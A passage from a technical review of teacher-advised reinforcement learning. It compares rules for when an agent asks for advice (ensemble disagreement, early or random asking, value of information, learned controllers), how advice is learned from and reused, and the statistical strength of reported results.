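| 5 / 5, early stop | 75% | 0.721 ± 0.041 | 0.593 ± 0.069 |

One-step advice did no better than no advice, while five-step advice raised success by 5 to 7 percentage points. These gains are about as large as the standard deviations. If the standard deviations measure the spread across three independent seeds, a 95% interval for the gain of five-step advice over no advice runs from about −5 to +18 points at density 0.75 and from −6 to +17 at density 1.0. These intervals are rough because the published figures mix differences between seeds with differences between test rounds. The five-step setting was also chosen as the best of five, which tends to exaggerate its lead.

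Longer advice also beat one-step advice with the other uncertainty score, the Wasserstein distance, which makes its advantage a little more convincing. With that score, one-step advice gave success rates of 0.643 and 0.476, five-step advice 0.726 and 0.578, and ten-step advice 0.679 and 0.606. But length was not the only thing that mattered, since ten steps of advice with a cooldown of twenty did no better than no advice.

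The clearest effect in the table is the harm from too much advice. At density 1.0, raising the budget from 50% to 75% lowered success by 13.6 points, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 21 on the same assumptions. The paper describes the budget both as a cap on requests and as the fraction of training during which advice is available. Only the second description fits this result, because with equal periods of advice and cooldown the teacher can never control more than half the steps, so a 75% cap would have had no effect. The agents with the larger budget probably did worse because they had only the last quarter of training to drive entirely on their own. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) also warns that relying too much on a teacher may hurt a student's final performance, and its method phases out the teacher's interventions during training.

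### Stopping early

The driving agent could also end a commitment period early, using a rule adapted from *AC-Teach*. Each head estimates the CVaR, the average of the worst outcomes, for the agent's preferred action and for the teacher's. The agent treats each set of estimates as a normal distribution and computes the probability *P* that its own action is better. It stops following the teacher when

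*P* > λρ*ᵗ*,

where *t* is the number of steps it has followed the teacher so far, λ is the initial confidence it requires, and ρ, which is below 1, lowers that requirement at every step.

Suppose the heads' estimates average 0.6 for the agent's action and 0.5 for the teacher's, with variances of 0.04 and 0.05. The difference has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of √0.09 = 0.3, so *P* is about 0.63. With λ and ρ both at 0.9, the requirement falls from 0.81 after one step to 0.66 after three and 0.59 after four, which is when the agent takes over.

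The agent prefers the action with the highest average CVaR, so *P* can never fall below 0.5 and the rule can't show that the teacher's action is probably better. *P* measures the heads' confidence in the agent's preferred action. If the variances in the example were a hundredth as large, *P* would exceed 0.99 and the agent would take over after one step, even if all the heads were wrong.

Early stopping made little difference with the 50% budget, but with the 75% budget it restored most of the lost success, perhaps because it gave a more confident agent extra practice late in training.

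### Learning from the answer

The driving agent stores advised steps in the same replay memory as its own and learns from their actual rewards. RCMP treats advice the same way. The teacher's action gets no special credit, so if it leads to a crash, the agent learns that it was bad. Some other methods give advised actions an artificially high reward, which assumes that the teacher is right.

*Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* adds a second loss that favours the teacher's action *a*ₜ:

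L = maxₐ [Q(*s*, *a*) + *m*(*a*)] − Q(*s*, *a*ₜ).

The margin *m*(*a*) is 0 for the teacher's action and 0.8 for every other action. Suppose a head assigns a value of 0.5 to moving up and 0.3 to moving right, and the teacher advises moving right. The loss is (0.5 + 0.8) − 0.3 = 1. It falls to zero only when the value for moving right exceeds the value for moving up by at least 0.8.

The agent learns from this loss before it has seen any reward, but the loss can conflict with the true values. In the gridworld, moving up is worth 0.729 and moving right 0.45, a gap of 0.279. If the teacher correctly advises moving up, an agent with perfect estimates would have a loss of 0.521, which would push its two estimates further apart. A weight on the loss controls this effect. The best weight was 0.00001 on Cart-Pole and 1 on the other three tasks. The paper does not test advice without the extra loss,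 so its results don't show how much the loss contributed.

Bonetta, Merler and colleagues (2026) ran that test in *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy*. Their agent asks when the entropy of its policy is high, a signal that needs no ensemble. The teacher is a vision-language model, which takes in images and text. The agent carries out the teacher's action for one step, and behavioural cloning then trains its policy to make that action more likely. When the researchers removed the cloning loss and left the trigger and the teacher unchanged, the average return fell from 1.000 to 0 on a card-matching task and from 0.688 to 0 on a task that involves crossing a room with lava. Replacing the vision-language model with a rule-based expert did not prevent the collapse. On the lava task, an agent with that expert scored 0.945 with cloning and 0 without it, although an agent with no teacher at all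 also scored 0.945.

These results come from three seeds per task, but the differences are very large. The results probably do not carry over to an agent like RCMP's, which uses Q-learning and can learn from an action no matter who chose it. Bonetta and colleagues used PPO, which improves a policy from actions the policy itself chose, and they excluded the teacher's actions from the policy update, so without cloning the policy had no direct way to learn from advice.

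### How good the teacher has to be

The methods make different assumptions about the teacher. Hou and colleagues require an optimal or nearly optimal expert. *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* assumes that the teacher performs well but not perfectly, and the driving agent only needs a teacher that can name an action. Bonetta and colleagues assume that the teacher is imperfect but informative.

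*Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* compared three teachers on Lunar Lander: a fully trained agent, the same agent with 40% of its actions replaced by random ones, and a partly trained agent that was weak but consistent. Students of the noisy teacher learned more slowly and reached worse final scores, while students of the weak teacher did almost as well as those of the fully trained one. Five steps of consistent advice can form a workable maneuver even if it isn't the best one. When 40% of actions are random, the chance of five in a row without a random one is only 0.6⁵, or about 8%.

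A teacher's own score is a poor guide to its usefulness. On an arithmetic card game with a top score of 10, Bonetta and colleagues found that Gemma 3 averaged −3.4 playing alone, but its student reached 10. Qwen3.5 averaged 0.175 alone, and its student scored 0. A teacher may only need to lead the student to a reward often enough for the student to learn the rest, whereas a player has to get a whole sequence of actions right every time. A teacher still needs some competence. On the lava task, random advice reduced the student's score from 0.945 to 0.

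### How advice lowers disagreement

Advised steps enter the training data, so the ensemble members learn about the states and actions the teacher chose. Their estimates for those states and actions converge, and the agent asks less often, whether or not the advice was good.

Take the earlier three-head example in which head 2 values moving up at −0.3 and the agent asks. The teacher wrongly says right every time. After many visits, all three heads have learned the true value of moving right, 0.45, but they have no new evidence about moving up, which is worth 0.729. The table shows what happens to the disagreement if nothing else changes the estimates:

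| | Up | Right | Average variance | Chosen action's variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before advice | 0.9, −0.3, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| After ordinary learning | 0.9, −0.3, 0.6 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.13 | 0 |
| With the extra loss | −0.35, −0.35, −0.35 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

With ordinary learning, an agent that uses the average variance keeps asking, because the heads still disagree about moving up. It gets the same wrong answer each time until its budget runs out. If it uses only the chosen action's variance, it stops asking, because the mean for moving right is now higher, at 0.45 against 0.4, and the heads agree on that action's value.

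The extra loss removes the disagreement that both scores measure. If the rewards hold the estimate for moving right at 0.45, every head's estimate for moving up falls to −0.35 because of the 0.8 margin. The heads now agree, but their average estimate for moving up is further from the truth than before the agent asked.

Random exploration can still correct the mistake, since with ordinary learning a few random moves up would show the agent that the detour is better. But with the extra loss, the stored advice would keep pushing the estimate down, so the correction would take more evidence or might never be complete. Bonetta and colleagues describe the same danger for their agent, since cloning a wrong action makes the policy more certain and future requests less likely. They tried giving less weight to advised actions that seemed to lead to poor returns, but this did not consistently work better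 than plain cloning.

A drop in requests is weak evidence that an agent has learned the task. Running test episodes without the teacher is a better check.

### Reusing advice

An agent can also learn to predict the teacher's answers and use those predictions instead of asking again. *Learning on a Budget via Teacher Imitation* (İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, 2021) gives the student a second network for this, separate from its value network. This second network trains on the states in which the student received advice and the actions the teacher advised. Its uncertainty is the variance of its outputs over 100 passes with dropout.

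The procedure has four parts:

1. While the budget lasts, the student asks the real teacher if the imitation network's uncertainty is above a cutoff. Before the network has trained for the first time, the student asks without this check.
2. The network retrains after 2,500 new answers, or after 50,000 steps if at least 1,250 new answers have arrived.
3. After each retraining, the student finds the stored states where the network reproduces the teacher's action. The new cutoff is the 90th percentile of the network's uncertainty in those states.
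4. If the uncertainty is below the cutoff, the student takes the action the network predicts. Otherwise, if it has not received advice, it follows its own policy.

The student decides at the start of each episode whether to allow reuse. The probability of allowing it starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.1 between steps 500,000 and 2 million, so that the student increasingly relies on its own policy.

Here the student asks when it can't predict the teacher's answer, not when its value estimates disagree, so it may ask even in states it has already mastered on its own. Sahir and colleagues combine the two signals. Their student asks the real teacher when its own value estimates are uncertain, and uses the imitation network once the budget has run out. It then no longer checks its own uncertainty first, so the network's advice can override its own choice in states where its estimates are reliable.

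In tests on five Atari games, İlhan and colleagues gave the student 25,000 answers over 5 million training steps. The student reused advice about 240,000 times in Enduro (5% of steps) and 890,000 times in Freeway (18%). The reused action matched what the teacher would have done 74% of the time in Enduro and 95% in Freeway. Some mismatches may be harmless, because several actions can be equally good.

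Reusing advice also repeats the teacher's mistakes. The uncertainty check measures the network's uncertainty about what the teacher would advise, and a consistently wrong teacher is easy to predict, so its bad advice can pass the check. İlhan and colleagues assume a competent teacher, which makes this less of a concern in their experiments.

The agent in *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (Liang and Cruz, 2026) stores individual pieces of advice instead of training a network to predict them. It compresses its last 16 states into a list of numbers, finds the five most similar situations in which it received advice, and reuses the advised actions if they are consistent enough. On a simulated four-legged robot, this method reused advice about 120,000 times, while a method that required exact matches never reused any. The agent learned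 faster early in training, though part of the gain may come from the compression network, which had already been trained on the teacher's actions.

Later in training, reuse could hold the agent back. When actions are continuous, the agent averages the stored actions, and the average can be worse than any of them. If one stored action steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, their average steers straight into it. A consistency check can reject such a pair, but it can't detect five similar pieces of advice that are all wrong. Looser matching helped the robot at first and then kept it from settling on a good policy. Liang and Cruz suggest that agents should combine fewer pieces of stored advice, or phase out reuse more quickly, as their own policies improve.

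## Whether asking by disagreement beats asking early or at random

Advice can help an agent whenever it comes, so outperforming an unadvised agent is only weak evidence that the rule for timing the advice is a good one. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* argues that advice is most useful when the agent is uncertain. To test this, researchers must compare agents that have the same teacher, learn from advice in the same way and receive the same number of advised steps, so that only the timing differs.

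### What to hold equal

The two natural controls for asking by disagreement are random advising and early advising. If asking by disagreement beats random advising, the timing of advice matters. If it also beats early advising, disagreement provides useful information beyond the fact that agents need more help early in training.

RCMP's agents left part of their budget unused while the controls used all of theirs, which makes the scores harder to compare. A cleaner procedure is to run the disagreement rule first, count the requests it actually makes, and give each control the same number.

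The rate of random asking matters too. With a budget of 1,000 requests and 100,000 training steps, an agent that asks at random on half its steps runs out of budget at about step 2,000, which is close to early advising. One that asks at random on 1% of its steps spreads its requests over the whole of training.

### Four control tasks

*Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* compared its sliding-window rule with a greedy agent, which asked at every step until its budget ran out, and a random agent, which asked with a fixed probability. The advised agents had the same budget, length of advice per request and extra loss. The table gives the median number of steps to solve each task over 20 runs. Agents with heads used the divergence between their ten heads as the signal, and agents with a noisy network used the chosen action's variance.

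| Task | Network | No advice | Early | Random | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | Heads | 8,000 | 8,000 | 7,500 | 7,000 |
| Acrobot | Heads | 57,000 | 45,000 | 31,000 | 25,000 |
| Mountain Car | Heads | 210,000 | 170,000 | 100,000 | 85,000 |
| Lunar Lander | Heads | 260,000 | 310,000 | 217,500 | 205,000 |
| Cart-Pole | Noisy | 13,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,500 |
| Acrobot | Noisy | 114,000 | 73,000 | 55,000 | 8,000 |
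| Mountain Car | Noisy | 190,000 | 295,000 | 170,000 | 230,000 |
| Lunar Lander | Noisy | 355,000 | 500,000 | 160,000 | 47,500 |

Asking by uncertainty was fastest in seven of the eight comparisons, which is the best published evidence for the method. But when uncertainty was measured by disagreement between a network's heads, most of the advantage over early advising came from not asking early. On Lunar Lander, the agent that asked by disagreement needed 105,000 fewer steps than the early-advised agent, and the agent that asked at random needed 92,500 fewer. Asking by disagreement took 6% to 19% fewer steps than asking at random, depending on the task.

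Even these margins may be too large. The paper reports choosing the best of four values for the proportion that sets the cutoff, separately for each task, but lists no such tuning for the random rate. If four settings are equally good and their results vary only by chance, the best result will be about one standard error above the average. The paper gives medians without intervals, so it is hard to know how much of a 6% gap this tuning could explain.

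The noisy networks gained much more on Acrobot and Lunar Lander, probably too much for tuning to explain. But on Mountain Car, the agent that asked when uncertain was slower than both the randomly advised agent and the agent with no teacher.

No teacher in the main tests met the standard for solving its own task. On Lunar Lander, for example, the teacher averaged 155 points against a target of 200. Such a teacher may hurt early advising most, because a student that follows it from the first step begins with mediocre play. Demonstrations collected before training had a similar problem. With the same number of demonstrated steps, a multi-head student that trained on them in advance took 500,000 steps on Lunar Lander, the full length of training, compared with 205,000 for the student that asked for advice during training.

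### Five Atari games

Sahir and colleagues ran a larger comparison, with ten runs on each of five Atari games. They measured uncertainty with dropout instead of separate heads, so the comparison tests asking by uncertainty more generally. The scores below are averages over all of training, with standard errors. In the last column, the agent also reuses stored advice through an imitation network.

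| Game | No advice | Early | Random | Uncertainty | Uncertainty and reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 770 ± 12 | 819 ± 7 | 833 ± 11 | 820 ± 8 | 822 ± 6 |
| Freeway | 20.4 ± 0.3 | 21.9 ± 0.2 | 19.5 ± 0.5 | 21.4 ± 0.3 | 23.5 ± 0.2 |
| Pong | −7.1 ± 1.0 | −3.6 ± 0.9 | −4.2 ± 1.4 | −4.1 ± 0.9 | 2.1 ± 0.2 |
| Q*bert | 1,463 ± 67 | 780 ± 65 | 1,232 ± 78 | 874 ± 54 | 1,200 ± 79 |
| Seaquest | 2,382 ± 128 | 3,740 ± 206 | 2,762 ± 166 | 3,739 ± 241 | 4,047 ± 207 |

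Uncertainty-driven advising did no better than early advising overall. It did better on two games and worse on three, and no gap exceeded about 1.5 standard errors. The two agents were similar by design, because the uncertainty-driven agent also began with a long run of early advice.

Uncertainty-based advising beat random advising by more than three standard errors on Freeway and Seaquest but lost by nearly four on Q*bert. The random agent accepted advice on half its steps until the budget ran out. Sahir and colleagues took most of their settings from İlhan and colleagues, who used a budget of 25,000 advised steps. With that budget, the random agent would have used up its advice after about 50,000 of the 5 million steps, so it too would have been advised early, though on every second step on average rather than on every step.

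Reusing advice made a bigger difference than the timing of requests. On Pong, it raised the uncertainty-driven agent's average score from −4.1 to 2.1. Sahir and colleagues also compared two agents that both reused advice. One asked when its own value estimates were uncertain, and the other asked when its imitation network could not predict the teacher. Their performance did not differ significantly on any game, although the researchers had expected the first agent to do better.

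On Q*bert, the best agent depends on whether researchers compare average or final scores. The agent without advice had the best average because it scored 523 in the first third of training, while the advised agents scored only 233 to 308. By the end, the agent that combined uncertainty and reuse scored 3,654, close to its teacher's 3,705, and the unadvised agent scored 2,679. The uncertainty-driven agent without reuse finished at 2,307, below the unadvised agent.

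### A cutoff that every state exceeds

*When to ASK* tests uncertainty as a trigger for asking for advice once training is over. The agent crosses FrozenLake, a grid of ice with holes, using a fixed policy. At each step, it adds its epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty scores from 100 dropout passes. If the sum is above a cutoff, a language model receives a description of the nearby squares and the policy's suggested move, then chooses the agent's move.

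Asking a language model for advice brought no meaningful gain on new maps of the size used in training. The policy alone earned an average reward of 0.79 on the largest of these maps, and adding a language model left that reward unchanged or lowered it. With the smallest model (half a billion parameters), the agent asked on 50% to 59% of its steps, but the answer differed from the policy's own suggestion in fewer than 0.3% of cases.

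The results were very different when an agent trained on 8 × 8 maps had to cross smaller ones. The policy alone almost never reached the goal. Combined with either of the two largest language models (32 and 72 billion parameters), it earned 0.95 on 4 × 4 maps and between 0.58 and 0.75 on 6 × 6 and 7 × 7 maps. But uncertainty was above the cutoff on every step, so the language model chose every move, and an agent that always asked would have done the same. The experiment therefore supports consulting a capable model on unfamiliar maps, but it does not test when to ask.

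*When to ASK* searched for the best uncertainty cutoff for each combination of language model and map size. Models of 3 to 14 billion parameters needed cutoffs above 0.9, which suppressed much of their unreliable advice, while the 72-billion-parameter model worked best with cutoffs below 0.55. Whether a given level of uncertainty justified asking therefore depended on which model was giving the advice.

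### Exactly equal numbers of requests

*Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026) reports the strictest test of when to ask for advice. Its agents learned two BabyAI tasks, GoToObj and GoToLocal, in which they had to walk to an object named in a written instruction. The teachers were two small language models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Each agent trained for 60 episodes, with 20 random seeds per method.

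An agent that asked whenever its epistemic uncertainty was high made 557 requests to the smaller model on GoToObj and had an average return of 0.087, compared with 0.093 without advice. The difference of −0.007 (from unrounded figures) has a 95% interval of ±0.008, so it could be due to chance, but the requests clearly did not help. A separate safety check compared each suggested action with the agent's own value estimates and approved only 8% of the suggestions this agent received.

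Without such a check, frequent requests hurt performance substantially. An agent that asked at every opportunity made about 3,400 requests and scored 0.056, because the model's poor suggestions overrode an improving policy. In another run with ten seeds, the heads disagreed so much that uncertainty exceeded the rule's cutoff in nearly every state. The agent using that rule made 3,362 requests and scored 0.071, while the agent without advice scored 0.188.

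The authors' own rule estimates, before asking, how much the answer is likely to improve the agent's return, and asks only if that is worth the price. On GoToObj, it beat no advice by 0.029 ± 0.016 with 75 requests. On GoToLocal, it made no measurable difference. To find out whether the gain came from timing, Shihab and colleagues gave the same number of requests to an agent that asked at random and to one that asked at the start. The last two columns show how far the authors' rule was ahead of each:

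| Task | Teacher | Requests | Lead over random | Lead over early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoToObj | 1.5B | 87 | 0.019 ± 0.018 | 0.010 ± 0.018 |
| GoToObj | 7B | 100 | 0.003 ± 0.017 | 0.009 ± 0.017 |
| GoToLocal | 1.5B | 60 | −0.014 ± 0.023 | 0.001 ± 0.022 |
| GoToLocal | 7B | 55 | −0.012 ± 0.024 | −0.003 ± 0.018 |

The disagreement rule beat random timing in one case out of four and early timing in none. Its one success is fragile because the interval barely excludes zero. An ordinary correction for eight comparisons would make the result non-significant, although the paper reports that it survives a correction. An earlier run gave a stronger result of 0.024 ± 0.014, but in that run the random agent made 8% fewer requests.

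Early advising also beat no advice on GoToObj, by 0.024 ± 0.017. Shihab and colleagues conclude that the benefit came from spending a modest number of requests on a task where advice helps, not from choosing the right states. Their conclusion is fair, but the test could easily have missed a useful advantage from choosing states. In the first row, the lead over early advising could be as large as 0.028, about the same as the whole benefit of advice.

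The same paper contains a small result in favour of disagreement. On a 9 × 9 gridworld observed as pixels, an agent that asked when its ensemble disagreed averaged 0.85 with about 65 requests. An agent that asked at random averaged −0.48 with 60 requests, and one without advice averaged 0.18. An agent that asked whenever a state was novel also averaged 0.85, but made 90 requests. The figures come from five seeds, without intervals, and Shihab and colleagues draw no conclusions about significance.

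### When advice is worth having

Treating uncertainty and the value of advice as separate quantities makes these results easier to understand. Advice improves the agent's next move only if it changes what the agent does, the change meaningfully affects the reward, and the teacher is right. Disagreement is evidence about the first condition but not about whether the teacher is right. The teacher's reliability clearly matters. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025), which trains an agent on a software-engineering task, found that advice significantly improved results when the adviser's uncertainty was at most 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, but not when it was 0.6 or more.

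Shihab and colleagues combine the three conditions in one calculation. In simplified form, the net value of asking is

V = Σ*_y* *p*(*y*) Q(*s*, *d*(*y*)) − Q(*s*, *a*₀) − *c*.

Here *p*(*y*) is the probability that the teacher gives answer *y*, *d*(*y*) is the action the agent would take after hearing it, *a*₀ is the action it would take without asking, and *c* is the penalty for a request in units of reward. The agent should ask if V is positive.

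Take the familiar square where moving up is worth 0.729, moving right 0.45 and moving down 0.22. Suppose a request costs 0.05, and the teacher says up 80% of the time and mistakenly says down otherwise. If the agent follows the answer, it can expect 0.8 × 0.729 + 0.2 × 0.22 = 0.627. What that is worth depends on the agent's own plan:

- If it was about to move right, V is 0.627 − 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.127, so it should ask. This remains true as long as the teacher is right more than 55% of the time.
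- If it was already going to move up, V is 0.627 − 0.729 − 0.05 = −0.152. Asking would be a mistake even if it were free.

The value of asking also depends on how much worse a wrong move is than a good one. In open space ten moves from the goal, a good move is worth 0.387 and a wrong one 0.314. If the agent is about to make a wrong move and the teacher is right 80% of the time, the answer raises the expected value by 0.059. Subtracting the penalty for asking leaves a V of only 0.009. The heads could disagree equally in all three situations.

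### Computing the value from an ensemble

The agent does not know the true values, so it can't put them into the formula. Using its own average estimates instead doesn't work because it already plans to take the action with the highest average, so no other action looks better and V is never positive. Asking only makes sense if the agent can learn something from the teacher's answer about which of its estimates is right.

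Decision theory has a standard way to measure the value of such information. *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011) illustrates it with a choice between a bond worth 1 and a stock that gains 3 with probability 2/3 and otherwise loses 4. The stock is worth 2/3 on average, so an uninformed buyer takes the bond. A buyer who could learn the outcome first would take the stock when it gains and the bond when it doesn't, for an average of 7/3. The information is worth the difference, 7/3 − 1 = 4/3. *Act or Clarify?* (2026), a study of when people ask clarifying questions, calls the same quantity expected regret and weighs it against the drawbacks of asking.

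An ensemble makes the calculation easy if the agent treats each of its *K* heads as an equally likely version of the truth:

value of information = (1/*K*) Σ*ᵢ* maxₐ Q*ᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − maxₐ (1/*K*) Σ*ᵢ* Q*ᵢ*(*s*, *a*).

In the example with three heads, the estimates for up and right were (0.9, 0.5), (0, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.2). Each head's highest estimate is 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6 respectively, which average 0.567. Moving up has the best mean, 0.5, so advice that is always correct would add 0.067 to the expected value of the current move. The whole gain comes from the second head, the only one that rates right above up. An agent with a penalty of 0.05 per request should ask here, but RCMP's cutoff of 0.11 would prevent it.

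This score also avoids the false alarms described earlier. Two heads with estimates of (10, 0) and (14, 4) have an average variance of 4, but both favor the first action, so the score is zero. The score is 0.5 for (1, 0) and (0, 1), and only 0.05 for (0.5, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.5). Because it is in units of reward, a designer who knows how much reward a request must gain to be worthwhile can use that amount as the cutoff instead of picking an arbitrary one. The score overstates the value of advice from a fallible teacher, and if all the heads share a mistake, it is zero and the agent does not ask.

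The calculation also leaves out what the agent learns for later. Shihab and colleagues give a simple lower bound for a situation that keeps recurring:

gain ≥ η*m*(*g* − ε) − *c*,

where η is the probability of a good answer, *m* is the number of times the agent can use it, *g* is the loss per visit from the agent's own choice, and ε is the loss that remains after good advice. The bound assumes that the agent can ignore a bad answer without loss and that its action does not affect how often the situation returns. With η = 0.8, *g* = 0.279, ε = 0 and *c* = 0.05, an answer is worth at least 0.17 if the agent uses it once and 4.4 if it uses it 20 times.

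Early advising is hard to beat during training, partly because an answer in the first episode can help in every later one, while an equally good answer near the end has little time to help. When Shihab and colleagues extended GoToObj to 500 episodes, their advised agent's lead over an unadvised one shrank to a non-significant 0.016 ± 0.022, and an agent given the same amount of advice early kept pace with the advised agent throughout. The exploration schedule also changed in that run, so the result is only suggestive.

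### The value is hard to estimate

A defender of simple disagreement can reply that the value of advice is the right basis for deciding when to ask, but is hard to measure. The agent has to predict the teacher's answer, its own response and the resulting reward, and each prediction can be wrong.

Shihab and colleagues' results support this reply. To measure the errors in the predicted gain, they copied the simulator in the middle of an episode, continued once with a request and once without, and compared the difference in results with the prediction. They then subtracted from each prediction a safety margin meant to cover the error 90% of the time. In states where the rule predicted a positive gain, the margin covered only 47% of the errors. Fitting a separate margin for those states raised this to 85% but did not measurably improve the agent's return.

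The margin calculated to give a mathematical guarantee was about 2.14, more than any answer could be worth on these tasks, so an agent that used it never asked. Even the weaker check is usually impossible outside a simulator, because researchers can't copy a situation and try it both ways.

The rule did much better where its value estimates could be checked exactly. In a chain of eight states, each with one secret action that leads onwards, it beat no advice by 0.027 ± 0.007. That was 47% of the improvement from perfect advice at every step, and it took 0.12 requests per episode instead of 7.8. The principle therefore seems sound, and the difficulty is estimating the value for a neural network that is still learning.

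### Learning when to ask

An agent can learn from experience which requests help, without modelling the teacher. Shihab and colleagues cite two earlier systems that take this approach. When2Ask learns when to request guidance from a language model, and Asking for Knowledge trains an agent to question an external source.

The most detailed recent test concerns language models that consult stronger ones. In *Ask Your Advisor*, Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026) paired a cheap model, which did all the work, with an expensive one that could only give advice. A separate controller called ARIA decided when to consult. It saw only how far the task had progressed, whether the latest output contained an error, and whether the cheap model had already received advice. This gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible states. For each state, ARIA learned the average result of consulting and of staying silent,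 where the result of a task was

G = Y − κN.

Y is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed, N is the number of consultations, and κ is the price of each. The table shows success rates, in percent, on software repairs (SWE-bench Verified), command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) and customer service (τ²-bench):

| Who decides when to consult | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
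| Nobody (cheap model alone) | 18.0 | 21.3 | 72.5 |
| The cheap model itself | 29.3 | 30.0 | 87.5 |
| Chance | 28.0 | 30.7 | 85.8 |
| Every opportunity, up to four | 34.0 | 35.3 | 87.5 |
| A fixed heuristic | 41.3 | 34.7 | 83.3 |
| ARIA | 48.0 | 34.7 | 93.3 |
| Nobody (expensive model alone) | 62.0 | 51.3 | 98.3 |

On SWE-bench, ARIA consulted about as often as random timing did (2.78 versus 2.53 times per task). ARIA's 20-point lead over random timing is the clearest sign in any of these studies that timing can matter. The 95% interval for that lead would be about 9 to 31 points if all 150 attempts per method were independent, but they were not quite independent, because each method attempted the same 50 tasks three times. ARIA's lead over the fixed heuristic, which consulted at the start, at the end and when progress stalled, is much less certain. On Terminal-Bench, where the tasks had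 less in common, ARIA only matched the heuristic.

Consulting at every opportunity up to a limit of four amounts to early advising, and on SWE-bench it did much worse than ARIA at almost the same cost. On BabyAI, by contrast, early advice was as good as any. A likely reason is that the cheap model did not learn from one task to the next, so advice at the start of one task could not improve its work on later ones. More than half of ARIA's consultations on SWE-bench came just before the model submitted its work, when it could still correct a mistake. On τ²-bench, 82% came in the middle of the task.

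The cheap model was poor at deciding when to request advice. Left to choose, it averaged only 0.41 requests per task on SWE-bench, and 77% of them came in the last third of the work. Sowietzki and colleagues argue that uncertainty alone is not a sufficient guide, since a model may recover from uncertainty without help or need advice when it appears confident.

Asking at the right time also doesn't ensure that the agent acts on the answer. Ignored advice was the main cause of 58% of ARIA's failures on SWE-bench. SWE-Protégé, which Sowietzki and colleagues describe as a related system, addresses this by training the weaker model to recognize when it needs an expert and to follow the expert's guidance.

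Learning a rule requires practice tasks where the teacher is available and success can be measured. The timings also differed between SWE-bench and τ²-bench, which suggests that a rule learned in one setting may not suit another. Ensemble disagreement needs neither practice tasks nor a record of successes, and this remains its main practical advantage. A learned rule could also take disagreement as an input, with training determining how much weight it gets. ARIA's 24 states include no measure of the model's uncertainty, so the experiment can't show whether adding one would have helped.
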